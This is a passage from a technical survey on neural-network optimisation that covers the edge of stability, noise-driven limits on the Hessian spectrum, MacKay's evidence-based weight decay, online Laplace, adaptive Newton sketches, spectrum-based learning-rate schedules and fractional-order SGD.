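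They found the same behaviour in fully connected and convolutional networks with several activation functions, in a small Transformer trained on text, and with both squared error and cross-entropy. With cross-entropy, the sharpness drops at the end of training, once the network is confident. The learning rate limits the sharpness. When they cut the rate from $2/200$ to $2/300$ partway through a run, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped near 300.

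Avoiding the edge of stability makes training very slow. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG image network with steps small enough to follow the smooth path of steepest descent, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the stability limit throughout would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, whereas a rate of 0.16 finished training in 329 steps. They also tried setting the rate at each step to one over the current sharpness, the textbook choice for a quadratic. This did much worse than a constant rate of one over the initial sharpness, which is a reason for caution with any algorithm that sets its step size from a measured spectrum.

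The edge of stability by itself constrains effective dimension only weakly, because it limits only the top of the spectrum. Raising the learning rate to 0.1 would force the largest curvature in the running example down from 100 to 20. If the other curvatures stayed the same, MacKay's count at $z=1$ would fall from 2.50 to 2.46. Cohen and colleagues found that the next few eigenvalues also rise and level off near $2/\eta$, but a few more steep directions change the count little because it depends mainly on the tail.

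### Noise constrains the whole spectrum

Noise from small batches also constrains the rest of the spectrum. *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (Mulayoff and Michaeli, 2023) derives the exact learning rate above which the expected squared distance from a minimum grows. The paper proves that this threshold never falls as the batch size $B$ grows. The threshold equals that of a simpler algorithm that takes a single-example step with probability about $1/B$ and a full-gradient step otherwise. Experiments on MNIST confirmed the predicted threshold.

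The exact formula involves matrices with as many rows as the square of the parameter count, so Mulayoff and Michaeli also give a simpler condition that every stable minimum must satisfy. For a minimum that fits every example,

$$\eta \le \frac{2\operatorname{Tr}H}{(1-q)\lVert H\rVert_F^2 + \frac{q}{n}\sum_i \lVert H_i\rVert_F^2}, \qquad q = \frac{n-B}{B(n-1)}$$

where $H_i$ is the Hessian of the loss on example $i$ and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In a network with one output and squared error, each $H_i$ has a single non-zero eigenvalue, so its Frobenius norm equals its trace. The average of the squared traces is at least the square of the average trace, and the condition becomes

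$$\operatorname{Tr}H \le \frac{2}{q\,\eta} \approx \frac{2B}{\eta}$$

Full-gradient descent limits the largest curvature to $2/\eta$. With single examples, the sum of all the curvatures has to stay below that same value.

Because MacKay's count is at most the trace divided by $z$, this also bounds the effective dimension by $2B/(\eta z)$. The bound is loose in practice. For the recipe of Maddox and colleagues, with batches of 128, a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.0001, the bound is 256 million directions if one ignores momentum, while a standard ResNet18 has about 11 million parameters.

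A limit on the Frobenius norm is more informative for large models. *The alignment property of SGD noise* (2022) proves one that depends on the learning rate and batch size but not on the number of parameters. Full-gradient stability only limits each of the $k$ curvatures to $2/\eta$, so the norm can reach $2\sqrt{k}/\eta$, which grows with $k$. In the paper's experiments, the trace increased significantly as the networks grew, while the Frobenius norm hardly changed. The participation ratio, which is the squared trace divided by the squared Frobenius norm, must therefore have risen with model size, meaning that larger networks spread their curvature over more directions, many of them weak.

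All these limits concern the average squared distance, which rare events can dominate. In an example from Meterez and colleagues, the curvature of one parameter is 1 or 3 with equal probability at each step, and $\eta = 1$. Each step then multiplies the distance to the minimum by 0 or $-2$. The average squared distance doubles at every step, but in almost every run the distance soon becomes 0 and stays there. A learning rate above the mean-square limit can therefore still work in a typical run.

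### Why small batches keep the sharpness below 2/η

With small batches, the sharpness of a network settles below $2/\eta$. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, looked for the quantity that does reach the limit. They found it in what they call batch sharpness, the curvature of each batch's own loss along that batch's gradient:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_B\big[g_B^\top H_B\, g_B\big]}{\mathbb{E}_B\big[\lVert g_B\rVert^2\big]}$$

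Here $g_B$ and $H_B$ are the gradient and Hessian for batch $B$. In a fully connected network, a five-layer convolutional network and a 14-layer ResNet, each trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, batch sharpness rose to $2/\eta$ and hovered there for every batch size. The ordinary sharpness levelled off below $2/\eta$, and the smaller the batch, the lower the level.

Changing the settings during training gave stronger evidence. When Andreyev and Beneventano raised the learning rate or reduced the batch size after batch sharpness had reached its limit, the loss spiked and the network moved to a flatter region. The ordinary sharpness was below both the old and the new $2/\eta$ at the time, so it could not have caused the spike. SGD oscillates even in flat regions, so an oscillating loss does not by itself show that training has reached the edge of stability. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness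 at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) makes the same point about the onset of oscillations. For large batches, *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that the ordinary sharpness still follows $2/\eta$, with a correction for the optimiser.

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, propose a mechanism for the gap. It builds on an explanation by Damian and colleagues of why full-gradient descent survives at the edge. Let $x$ be the distance from the valley floor along the steepest direction and $y$ the amount by which the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. Three effects interact:

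- ordinary descent raises the sharpness at a rate $\alpha$ per unit of training time;
- each step turns $x$ into $-(1+\eta y)x$, so the swings grow when $y$ is positive;
- large swings push the parameters towards flatter regions, lowering the sharpness at a rate $\beta x^2/2$.

The sharpness is steady when the average of $x^2$ is $2\alpha/\beta$. Without noise, the swings stay at that size only if $y$ is about zero. Gradient noise adds a random kick at every step, so to keep the swings from growing, the multiplier has to be slightly less than 1 in size. That makes $y$ negative. If $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance of the gradient noise along the steepest direction, the sharpness settles at about

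$$\frac{2}{\eta} - \frac{\eta\,\beta\,\sigma_u^2}{4\alpha}$$

Since $\sigma_u^2$ is proportional to $1/B$, the gap should be too. Liao and colleagues trained a fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at $\eta = 0.01$. The sharpness settled at 207.8 with full gradients, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. In a convolutional network, it settled at 202 with full gradients and 131 with batches of 50. For the fully connected network, the gap shrank roughly as $B^{-1.27}$. The predicted size of the gap depends heavily on how one measures $\alpha$, so the experiments test only how the gap scales.

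Two findings by Andreyev and Beneventano count against the formula. They measured the gap between the sharpness and $2/\eta$ over many learning rates and architectures and found that it followed no consistent power law in the batch size. When they added artificial noise to full gradients, the sharpness stayed well below $2/\eta$ only if the noise kept the structure of mini-batches by randomly reweighting the examples. Gaussian noise did not have this effect, even with the same covariance as SGD noise. The formula uses only the variance of the noise along one direction, so it predicts a gap in both cases. Varying the batch changes the Hessian from step to step as well as the gradient, and the simple model leaves that out.

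### The edge in a language model

Most of these experiments use small image classifiers, but Meterez and colleagues tested the 150-million-parameter language model. They took saved checkpoints, replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation, and continued training with the learning rate and batch size multiplied by factors from 1/4 to 4. They ran each combination with ten different orderings of the data and counted how many runs diverged. The model used Adam, which rescales each parameter's step, so the relevant curvatures are those after rescaling. They held the rescaling fixed during the test.

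The model was close to a limit set by noise with batches of 1 or 64 sequences, and close to the limit set by the largest curvature with batches of 1,024. Near the noise limit, a smaller batch could make training diverge. Changing only the learning rate could not have distinguished the two limits. According to Meterez and colleagues, Cai and colleagues changed only the learning rate, for models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, and concluded that small-batch training does not take place at the edge.

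On a quadratic, the loss that training can still remove along a direction is the squared gradient along it divided by twice its curvature. Theories of SGD commonly assume that this quantity falls faster than $1/j$, where $j$ numbers the directions from most to least curved, so that the total stays finite however large the model. In the part of the tail that Meterez and colleagues could measure, it fell only as $j^{-0.1}$ to $j^{-0.2}$ for the Gauss-Newton matrix and $j^{-0.3}$ to $j^{-0.6}$ for the Hessian. A count that includes only the strongly curved directions would therefore miss most of the remaining loss.

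Rare words and rarely active units can leave the value Adam divides by close to zero for some parameters, and the next gradient that reaches them causes an enormous step. Meterez and colleagues therefore removed the 1% of sequences with the largest rescaled curvature from the stability test. Without this filter, nearly every combination of settings diverged after a single spike.

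## Adjusting weight decay, step size and algorithm size from the spectrum

The learning rate and batch size shape the spectrum, but a program can also measure the spectrum, or a quantity that depends on it, and change a setting in response. The oldest method of this kind sets the strength of weight decay, and its update rule contains the effective dimension.

### MacKay's rule for weight decay

The rule chooses the prior precision $z$ that maximises the evidence, which is the probability of the training data averaged over parameter settings drawn from the prior. MacKay shows that the evidence is roughly the probability of the data under the best-fitting parameters multiplied by the "Occam factor", which is the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. If the prior allows one parameter a range of 10 and the data narrow it to 0.1, the Occam factor is 0.01. Lowering $z$ lets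 the model fit more closely but widens the prior, which makes the Occam factor smaller, so the evidence usually peaks at an intermediate $z$.

For a linear model with normal noise, the logarithm of the evidence is, up to terms that do not depend on $z$,

$$-M(\theta) + \frac{k}{2}\log z - \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log(\lambda_i+z)$$

where $M$ is the penalised error from the Bayesian derivation, $\theta$ is its minimum and $\lambda_i$ are the curvatures of the total loss. Changing $z$ also moves $\theta$, but $M$ is flat at its minimum, so that movement has no first-order effect. Setting the derivative with respect to $z$ to zero gives

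$$\frac{k}{z} - \lVert\theta\rVert^2 - \sum_i\frac{1}{\lambda_i+z} = 0$$

Multiplying by $z$ and writing $k$ as a sum of $k$ ones gives

$$z\lVert\theta\rVert^2 = \sum_i\left(1-\frac{z}{\lambda_i+z}\right) = N_{\text{eff}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad z \leftarrow \frac{N_{\text{eff}}}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}$$

The right-hand side depends on the old $z$, so one applies the rule repeatedly. The rule sets the prior variance $1/z$ to the average squared size of the parameters, but divides by the number of determined parameters instead of $k$, because the prior has already pushed the other parameters to about zero.

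Suppose that the total-loss curvatures are 100, 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and that the least-squares value along every eigenvector is 2. Starting from $z=1$, the updates are:

| Update | Old $z$ | Effective dimension | Squared length of $\theta$ | New $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.50 | 8.26 | 0.303 |
| 2 | 0.303 | 3.02 | 10.35 | 0.291 |
| 3 | 0.291 | 3.03 | 10.42 | 0.291 |

The raw parameter count in place of $N_{\text{eff}}$ would make $z$ settle at about 0.53, nearly twice as strong.

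The rule does not always settle. With one direction of curvature $\lambda$ and least-squares value $a$, the update simplifies to

$$z \leftarrow \frac{\lambda+z}{\lambda a^2}$$

For $\lambda=1$ and $a=2$, the weight decay converges to 1/3. For $a=0.5$, it goes from 1 to 8, 36 and 148 and grows without limit, which shrinks the parameter to zero. The boundary is $\lambda a^2=1$, where the least-squares value is exactly one standard error from zero, so the rule removes a parameter whose estimate is smaller than its standard error.

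MacKay's *Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition* describes automatic relevance determination, which gives the weights leaving each input their own regularisation constant $z$. This is useful when some inputs may be irrelevant. The competition, organised by American heating and refrigeration engineers in 1992–93, asked entrants to predict a building's energy use from the weather. MacKay entered small networks with four to eight hidden units and won by a significant margin. On the main problem, he updated 28 of these constants while training each model, which took about a day on a Sun 4 workstation. He computed the inverse of the full matrix $A$, which is practical for a few hundred parameters.

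To test the extra constants, MacKay continued training the final networks with only three constants. Their error on held-out data rose by between 5% and 30%. The benefit of separate constants was less clear on the competition's test period, where they made the error 9% lower for electricity and 4% lower for cooling water, but 7% higher for heating water. MacKay ranked the models by validation error because the evidence was hard to compute numerically, so he still needed held-out data, which the method is advertised as avoiding.

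### From small networks to online Laplace

Applying the rule to a network requires an estimate of its curvature. Foresee and Hagan (1997), in *Gauss-Newton approximation to Bayesian learning*, reduced the extra computation by placing the rule inside Levenberg-Marquardt training, which already builds the Gauss-Newton matrix to calculate each step. The same matrix can then be used to calculate the effective dimension. This works only for networks small enough that the matrix fits in memory.

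Later methods for larger networks are called online Laplace. Laplace's method is the usual normal approximation to the posterior, and "online" means that the weight decay changes during training. MacKay's earlier procedure trained the network to convergence, updated the constants and then retrained it from scratch, which is impractical for a large model.

Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, give each layer its own $z$. In the image experiments, ordinary training runs for ten passes through the data. The algorithm then makes one more pass to estimate the curvature, takes 100 gradient steps on the logarithms of the constants to raise the estimated evidence, and resumes training. In place of the full matrix it uses K-FAC, or only the diagonal of the Gauss-Newton matrix or of the empirical Fisher. The gradient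 for layer $l$ is

$$\frac{\partial \log\text{evidence}}{\partial \log z_l} = \frac12\left(N_l - z_l\lVert\theta_l\rVert^2\right)$$

where $N_l$ is the layer's share of the effective dimension. It is zero exactly where MacKay's rule would leave $z_l$ unchanged. Errors in the count therefore pass straight into the weight decay. Dropping the interactions between layers makes $N_l$ too high, and if it is 20% too high, one application of MacKay's rule makes the layer's weight decay 20% too strong.

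Running K-FAC every ten passes roughly doubles the training time. Cross-validation could try only two settings in that time. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, without data augmentation.

| Dataset and network | Cross-validation | Online, K-FAC | Online, diagonal empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.22 | 98.38 | 97.05 |
| FashionMNIST, fully connected | 88.09 | 89.83 | 85.72 |
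| FashionMNIST, convolutional | 91.39 | 92.06 | 91.69 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 77.41 | 80.46 | 80.17 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 83.73 | 86.11 | 85.82 |

K-FAC did better than cross-validation throughout. Part of the gain may come from having a separate constant for every layer, up to about 400 in a ResNet, which is too many for cross-validation to search. The crude diagonal version worked for convolutional networks but failed for fully connected ones. When trained with flipped and shifted copies of the CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary ResNet matched the accuracy of the online method, but its probabilities were still less reliable. The online method matched or outperformed the cross-validated alternatives on six of eight small regression datasets, but on the yacht dataset the version with the full Gauss-Newton matrix had a test loss of 5.89, against 1.01 for the best alternative.

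After training, the evidence can also rank architectures. Across about 40 networks per dataset, the rank correlation between evidence and test accuracy was 0.97 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 0.69 on FashionMNIST.

Laplace's method assumes that the parameters are at a minimum of the penalised loss, which they are not during training. Lin, Antorán and Hernández-Lobato (2023), in *Online Laplace Model Selection Revisited*, explain why the updates can work anyway. At each step they compare the network with its tangent model, a linear model that has the same outputs and slopes at the current parameters and whose evidence has an exact formula. Online Laplace maximises a lower bound on this evidence, and the two are equal once both the parameters and the constants have converged.

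Lin and colleagues tested this on networks with 50 hidden units and five regression datasets, applying MacKay's rule after every full-gradient step. Online Laplace was the best method or a close second on every dataset. A version that used the tangent model's exact evidence, a more accurate objective than online Laplace's, took larger steps in the constants, became unstable, and did worst on two datasets.

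The evidence also peaked very early in training, before the test error reached its lowest point. That counts against another proposal by Immer and colleagues, which is to stop training when the evidence is highest.

Normalisation layers rescale a network's internal values, so multiplying the weights that feed one of them by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged. Weight decay can then always lower the penalised loss by shrinking those weights, so the assumption that this loss has a minimum fails. The same multiplication makes the squared length of the weights 100 times larger and their curvatures 100 times smaller. If the layer has its own $z$, MacKay's rule divides that $z$ by 100 and the effective dimension stays the same. If all layers share one $z$ equal to 1, the contribution of a direction with curvature 1 to the effective dimension falls from 0.50 to 0.01.

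Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning*, therefore recommend using a separate constant for each normalised group of weights and taking the parameter length from the minimum of the tangent model instead of from the network's own weights. On a ResNet-50 with 23 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10, the second change cut the test loss from 0.570 to 0.190, and a simplified tangent model cut it to 0.112. Separate constants then lowered it only to 0.109. They helped more in a ResNet-50 without normalisation layers, where the scaling argument does not apply, lowering the loss from 0.128 to 0.096.

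These gains concern the model's uncertainty. Antorán and colleagues choose the constants after training and keep the network's outputs as the central prediction, so the constants change only the spread around it. Immer and colleagues and Lin and colleagues instead use the count to change what the network learns.

### Choosing the size of a Newton sketch

Effective dimension can also determine how much computation an algorithm needs. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, which divides it by the curvature along each eigenvector, so steep and flat directions converge at the same speed. With $n$ examples and $d$ parameters, each step takes about $nd^2$ operations. A Newton sketch reduces the work for convex losses whose Hessian has the form

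$$H = B^\top B + \mu I$$

where $B$ has one row per example and $\mu I$ comes from a penalty such as weight decay. The algorithm multiplies $B$ by a random matrix with only $m$ rows, which replaces the $n$ rows of $B$ with $m$ random combinations of them, and then solves the smaller problem.

Earlier theory required the sketch size $m$ to be about $d$. *Adaptive Newton Sketch* (Lacotte, Wang and Pilanci, 2021) proves that $m$ can be roughly proportional to the largest value of MacKay's count, with $z=\mu$, over all parameter settings whose loss is no higher than the starting loss. Sketching errors hardly matter along directions with curvature far below $\mu$, because the known term $\mu I$ dominates there.

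The number of rows needed, $m$, is not known in advance, so the algorithm starts with a small $m$ and tests each step. Far from the minimum, a step passes if the loss falls by at least a fixed amount. Nearer to it, the test uses the Newton decrement, $\sqrt{g^\top H^{-1}g}$, where $g$ is the gradient. The square of the decrement is an upper limit on the remaining excess loss. In the setting with the simplest guarantee, a step passes if the estimated decrement falls to 72% of its previous value or less, which roughly halves the limit on the excess loss. If a step fails, the parameters stay the same and $m$ doubles. Starting from 16 rows, six doublings give 1,024. The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the final $m$ is proportional to the effective dimension, even though the algorithm never calculates it.

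The comparison below leaves out constant factors. $\delta$ is the target accuracy, $\kappa$ is the largest curvature divided by the smallest, and $D$ is the effective dimension.

| Method | Operations | Sketch rows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $\kappa\,nd\log(1/\delta)$ | none |
| Newton's method | $nd^2\log\log(1/\delta)$ | none |
| Newton sketch of fixed size | $nd\log d\,\log(1/\delta)$ | $d$ |
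| Adaptive sketch | $nd\log^2 D\,\log(d/\delta)$ | $D$ |

If $D$ is close to $d$, the adaptive version is slower than the fixed one because it spends time on failed attempts. A stricter test gives quadratic convergence, in which the number of correct digits roughly doubles at each step, but the guarantee then requires more than $dD/\delta$ rows and $n$ of at least $d^2D^2/\delta^2$. With 780 parameters, an effective dimension of 50 and an accuracy of 0.01, that is about 15 trillion examples, compared with a few hundred for the linear version.

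Lacotte and colleagues timed the method on four processor cores, using logistic regression problems that included one with 30,000 MNIST images and 780 parameters and another with 50,000 examples and 20,958 parameters. The adaptive sketch reached a small error in less processor time than the fixed-size sketch, full Newton steps and four gradient methods. The theory holds for these problems, which are convex and have an explicit penalty. The proofs also need a limit on third derivatives, and neural networks satisfy neither this limit nor the convexity condition.

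### Learning-rate schedules from the Hessian spectrum

Learning-rate schedules usually lower the rate during a run to reduce the error from gradient noise. On a quadratic loss, the best rate after $t$ steps for a direction of curvature $\lambda$ is about $1/(\lambda t)$, but all directions must share one rate. The classical schedule $1/(L+\mu t)$, where $L$ is the largest curvature and $\mu$ now stands for the smallest, is right only for the flattest direction.

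*Eigencurve* (Pan, Ye and Zhang, 2021) divides the run into stages, one for each doubling of the curvature from $\mu$ to $L$. If $s_i$ eigenvalues lie between $2^i\mu$ and $2^{i+1}\mu$, stage $i$ gets a share of the steps proportional to $\sqrt{s_i}$. The inverse step size $1/\eta$ starts at $L$ and rises by $2^i\mu$ per step during stage $i$. The first stage covers the flattest directions, which are usually the most numerous, so the step size falls slowly for most of the run and quickly at the end.

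If a spectrum spans ten doublings, from about 0.001 to 1, and each doubling has a quarter as many eigenvalues as the one below, then each stage lasts half as long as the previous one. The rates for 2,048 steps are shown below, beside those of the popular cosine schedule, which falls from its starting value to zero along half a cosine wave.

| Share of the run completed | Eigencurve | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
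| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3/4 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 7/8 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0 |

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 the two curves were much closer. Pan and colleagues suggest that the cosine schedule works well because it suits spectra with many small eigenvalues and few large ones.

For SGD on a quadratic, if the noise covariance is at most $\sigma^2H$, they prove that the part of the final excess loss due to noise is at most

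$$\frac{15\,\sigma^2}{T}\Big(\sum_i\sqrt{s_i}\Big)^2$$

after $T$ steps. The best achievable rate is $d\sigma^2/T$. In the example the squared sum is about $3d$, and it would be $10d$ if all ten groups were equally large, so an uneven spectrum brings the schedule closer to the best rate. A second term covers the starting error. It shrinks only once $T$ is well above $\kappa$, and with 2,048 steps and $\kappa=1{,}024$ it is still as large as the starting error itself.

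The bound also depends on the raw number of parameters, whereas the single-pass bound of Zou and colleagues depends on the effective dimension. A ResNet18 has about 11 million parameters, and 100 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 take about 39,000 steps, so even the best rate, $d\sigma^2/T$, is about 280 times $\sigma^2$. The theory therefore motivates the schedule but does not explain its results on networks.

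Those results are good for short runs. Pan and colleagues used SGD without momentum and repeated each experiment five times. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, was:

| Network and passes through the data | Tuned step decay | Cosine | Eigencurve |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 10 | 81.99 | 84.23 | 85.62 |
| GoogLeNet, 10 | 88.32 | 90.56 | 90.65 |
| VGG16, 10 | 86.79 | 87.99 | 88.73 |
| ResNet-18, 100 | 93.97 | 94.04 | 94.05 |
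| GoogLeNet, 100 | 94.18 | 94.62 | 94.75 |
| VGG16, 100 | 92.36 | 93.17 | 92.88 |

Eigencurve beat the cosine schedule by 1.4 points on ResNet-18 in the short training run, but had no meaningful advantage in the long one. It did better in ridge regression with 123 features, where the loss is quadratic and the spectrum is exact. After five passes its excess loss was 0.00068, compared with 0.00117 for cosine and 0.00093 for exponential decay.

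Eigencurve measures the spectrum once, before the run, which takes considerable computation for a large model. Pan and colleagues found that a spectrum borrowed from a similar setting also works, which saves computation and means that the exact spectrum of the network matters little. They also derived schedules that need no spectrum. Elastic step decay, for example, can halve the learning rate after 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on of the run.

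A fixed spectrum only roughly describes a network in training, as Meterez and colleagues found with their language model. A schedule that plans the whole run from one spectrum relies on the spectrum keeping its general shape, even though the individual curvatures change.

### Adjusting the rate from one extra loss evaluation

A controller can also react to the current curvature without computing any eigenvalues. De Roos, Jidling and colleagues (2021), in *A Probabilistically Motivated Learning Rate Adaptation for Stochastic Optimization*, compare how much a step lowered the loss with how much it was expected to. After each step, their algorithm evaluates the loss again on the same batch, because the difference between two batches could easily be larger than the effect of one step.

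For plain SGD, let $g$ be the batch gradient and $c$ the curvature of the batch loss along it. The step lowers the loss by about

$$\eta\lVert g\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\eta^2c\lVert g\rVert^2$$

The learning rate $\eta$ is ideal for this direction if $c = 1/\eta$, in which case the decrease is $\tfrac12\eta\lVert g\rVert^2$. The algorithm uses that value as its prediction, and the ratio of actual to predicted decrease is

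$$\frac{\eta\lVert g\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\eta^2c\lVert g\rVert^2}{\tfrac12\eta\lVert g\rVert^2} = 2-\eta c$$

If the ratio is above 4/3, the curvature is below $2/(3\eta)$ and the algorithm multiplies the learning rate by 1.2. If the ratio is below 3/4, the curvature is above $5/(4\eta)$ and the algorithm halves the rate. Otherwise it leaves the rate alone. The rate changes gradually, so one unusual batch has little effect. Starting from 0.00001, the rate can reach 0.1 in 51 steps.

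The controller keeps $c$ near $1/\eta$, half the $2/\eta$ that batch sharpness, an average of the same curvature, reaches at the edge of stability. This may not always work well for a network whose curvature keeps rising, because the controller would keep lowering the learning rate, much like the one-over-sharpness rule that did badly for Cohen and colleagues.

De Roos and colleagues tried initial rates from 0.00001 to 1 on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and a large set of photographed house numbers. Whatever the initial rate, the adaptive versions usually finished close to the best accuracy for the task. Very large initial rates sometimes prevented learning and small ones never did, so the researchers suggest starting between 0.0001 and 0.001. Plain SGD fell behind in some tests. The controller worked badly with momentum, which adds part of the previous steps to each new one, at the usual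 setting of 0.9, so they lowered it to 0.5. The accuracies were measured on the training data, so they are evidence that the method fits data reliably but don't measure how well the models generalise.

One pass through the data took 41% longer on average. The table compares this with the other controllers.

| Controller | Measurement | What it adjusts | How often | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
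| Online Laplace (Immer and colleagues) | approximate curvature and length of each layer's weights | weight decay | every 5 to 10 passes in larger runs | about doubles training time |
| Adaptive Newton sketch (Lacotte and colleagues) | progress of each step | number of sketch rows | after each failed step | the failed steps |
| Eigencurve (Pan and colleagues) | whole Hessian spectrum | learning-rate schedule | once | one estimate of the spectrum |
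| Decrease ratio (de Roos and colleagues) | batch loss before and after the step | learning rate | every step | 41% |

Only online Laplace and Eigencurve estimate curvature over the whole parameter space. The sketch method uses a progress test to choose a sketch size that follows the effective dimension, which is much closer to what de Roos and colleagues do.

A spectrum helps set the learning rate mainly because it includes directions in which the current gradient is small. Suppose a quadratic loss has curvatures of 100 and 1, and the parameters are 0.001 from the minimum along the steep direction and 1 away along the flat one. The curvature along the gradient is only 1.98, so a rate of 0.5 gives a ratio of 1.01 and the controller keeps that rate. But each step at that rate multiplies the error along the steep direction by $-49$. The next step raises the loss from 0.25 to 288, and the controller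 starts halving the rate. By the time the rate is below the stable limit of 0.02, the loss has reached 2.7 billion. Knowing the largest eigenvalue alone would have ruled out the rate of 0.5 from the start. This case is less likely in practice because SGD usually keeps some error in the steep directions.

The full spectrum is more useful than the decrease ratio for decisions that extend beyond the next step. The ratio cannot show how many flat directions remain to be learned, which Eigencurve uses to divide up the run. It also cannot set the weight decay, because a step that fits noise lowers the training loss as well as one that fits the signal. MacKay's rule separates noise from signal by comparing the size of the parameters with the number of parameters that the data determine. The experiments with online Laplace are therefore the strongest evidence here for using effective dimension to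 steer training, although they cover small images and small regression problems.

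## Setting the order of fractional gradient descent by effective dimension

The optimiser 2SEDFOSGD computes the two-scale effective dimension (2sED) of each layer at every step and uses it to set an exponent in the update rule. The 2sED is a weighted average of the raw parameter count and a Fisher term. The exponent comes from fractional calculus, which extends differentiation to orders that are not whole numbers. Partohaghighi, Marcia and Chen analyse the optimiser for convex losses in *Effective Dimension Aware Fractional-Order Stochastic Gradient Descent for Convex Optimization Problems* (2025) and for non-convex losses in *More Optimal Fractional-Order Stochastic Gradient Descent for Non-Convex Optimization Problems* (2025).

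### From a fractional derivative to a learning rate

The update rule starts from the Caputo derivative. For an order $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and a starting point $t_0$, it is

$$D^\alpha f(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(1-\alpha)}\int_{t_0}^{t}\frac{f'(\tau)}{(t-\tau)^{\alpha}}\,d\tau$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. The formula adds up all the slopes between $t_0$ and $t$ and gives the most recent ones the most weight. For $f(t)=t^2$ and $t_0=0$, the result at $t=1$ approaches 2, the ordinary slope, as $\alpha$ approaches 1. It is 1.50 for $\alpha=0.5$, and it approaches 1, the value of the function itself, as $\alpha$ approaches 0. The attraction for optimisation is that such a derivative depends on the whole path, so an algorithm built on it could learn from its history.

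Most of that history disappears in the derivation of the algorithm. Partohaghighi, Marcia and Chen (2025), in *Tail-Index-Awareness in Fractional Order Stochastic Gradient Descent*, write the Caputo derivative as an infinite series and keep only the first term, which is a slope times $(t-t_0)^{1-\alpha}/\Gamma(2-\alpha)$. They then reset the starting point at every step to the previous parameter setting. The result is fractional-order SGD (FOSGD):

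$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\mu_t}{\Gamma(2-\alpha)}\big(\lVert\theta_t-\theta_{t-1}\rVert+\delta\big)^{1-\alpha} g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the batch gradient, $\mu_t$ is the base learning rate, and $\delta$, typically $10^{-6}$, keeps the step from vanishing when the previous step was zero. Yang, Mo and colleagues (2023) introduced the rule in *The Improved Stochastic Fractional Order Gradient Descent Algorithm*, along with versions with momentum and with an adaptive learning rate.

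With $\alpha=1$ the extra factor equals 1 and the rule is plain SGD. With any other order, everything in front of $g_t$ is still a single positive number for each layer, so FOSGD is SGD with a learning rate that depends on how far the layer moved last time. It cannot slow down steep directions and speed up flat ones within a layer, because the update always points exactly against the layer's gradient. (The algorithm as printed has absolute-value bars around the last change, which could also mean a separate factor for each parameter. The proofs use the length of the whole layer's change.)

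The rule also forgets quickly. Let $s_t$ be the length of step $t$. Ignoring $\delta$,

$$\log s_{t+1} = \log\frac{\mu_t\lVert g_t\rVert}{\Gamma(2-\alpha)} + (1-\alpha)\log s_t$$

At $\alpha=0.98$, doubling one FOSGD step makes the next step 1.4% longer and the one after that 0.03% longer, whereas momentum at the usual setting of 0.9 still gives a gradient from ten steps ago 35% of its original weight. If the gradient keeps the same length, the FOSGD step length settles at $(\mu\lVert g\rVert/\Gamma(2-\alpha))^{1/\alpha}$. Where plain SGD would take steps of length 0.001, FOSGD at $\alpha=0.98$ takes steps of about 0.00088, the same as SGD with a 12% lower learning rate.

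FOSGD rescales the current step by a power law. Its update contains no sum of past gradients, although Partohaghighi and colleagues describe it as a partial summation of them. Raubitzek, Goldenits and colleagues (2026), in *Fractional Optimizers Meet Fractal Activation Functions*, distinguish methods that rescale the current step in this way from methods that store past gradients.

Raubitzek and colleagues build a method with real fractional memory from Grünwald–Letnikov weights, which come from another definition of the fractional derivative. For order 0.9, the current gradient has weight 1, the previous one $-0.9$, and the one before that $-0.045$. The first eight weights add up to only 0.018, so a run of similar gradients almost cancels out. For order 1.5 the sum is negative, and the parameters would move uphill. To make the method usable, they discard the weighted sum whenever it points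 against the current gradient, and otherwise rescale it to the current gradient's length. FOSGD needs neither safeguard because it stores no past gradients.

### One step of 2SEDFOSGD

FOSGD leaves the user to choose $\alpha$, and Partohaghighi and colleagues argue that the best value varies between tasks and even between stages of one training run. Their algorithm therefore sets it automatically. After a first step of plain SGD, it repeats the following:

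1. Compute the batch gradient $g$ of each layer.
2. Update a running estimate of each layer's Fisher matrix, $F \leftarrow (1-\gamma)F + \gamma\,gg^\top$, where $\gamma$ sets how fast old gradients fade.
3. Calculate the layer's 2sED from the eigenvalues of $F$.
4. Divide it by the largest 2sED that any layer has had so far, and set $\alpha = \alpha_0 - \beta \times \text{ratio}$.
5. Take the FOSGD step for that layer with its own $\alpha$.

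The running estimate in the second step is the algorithm's only long memory of past gradients, and it can affect the update only through $\alpha$.

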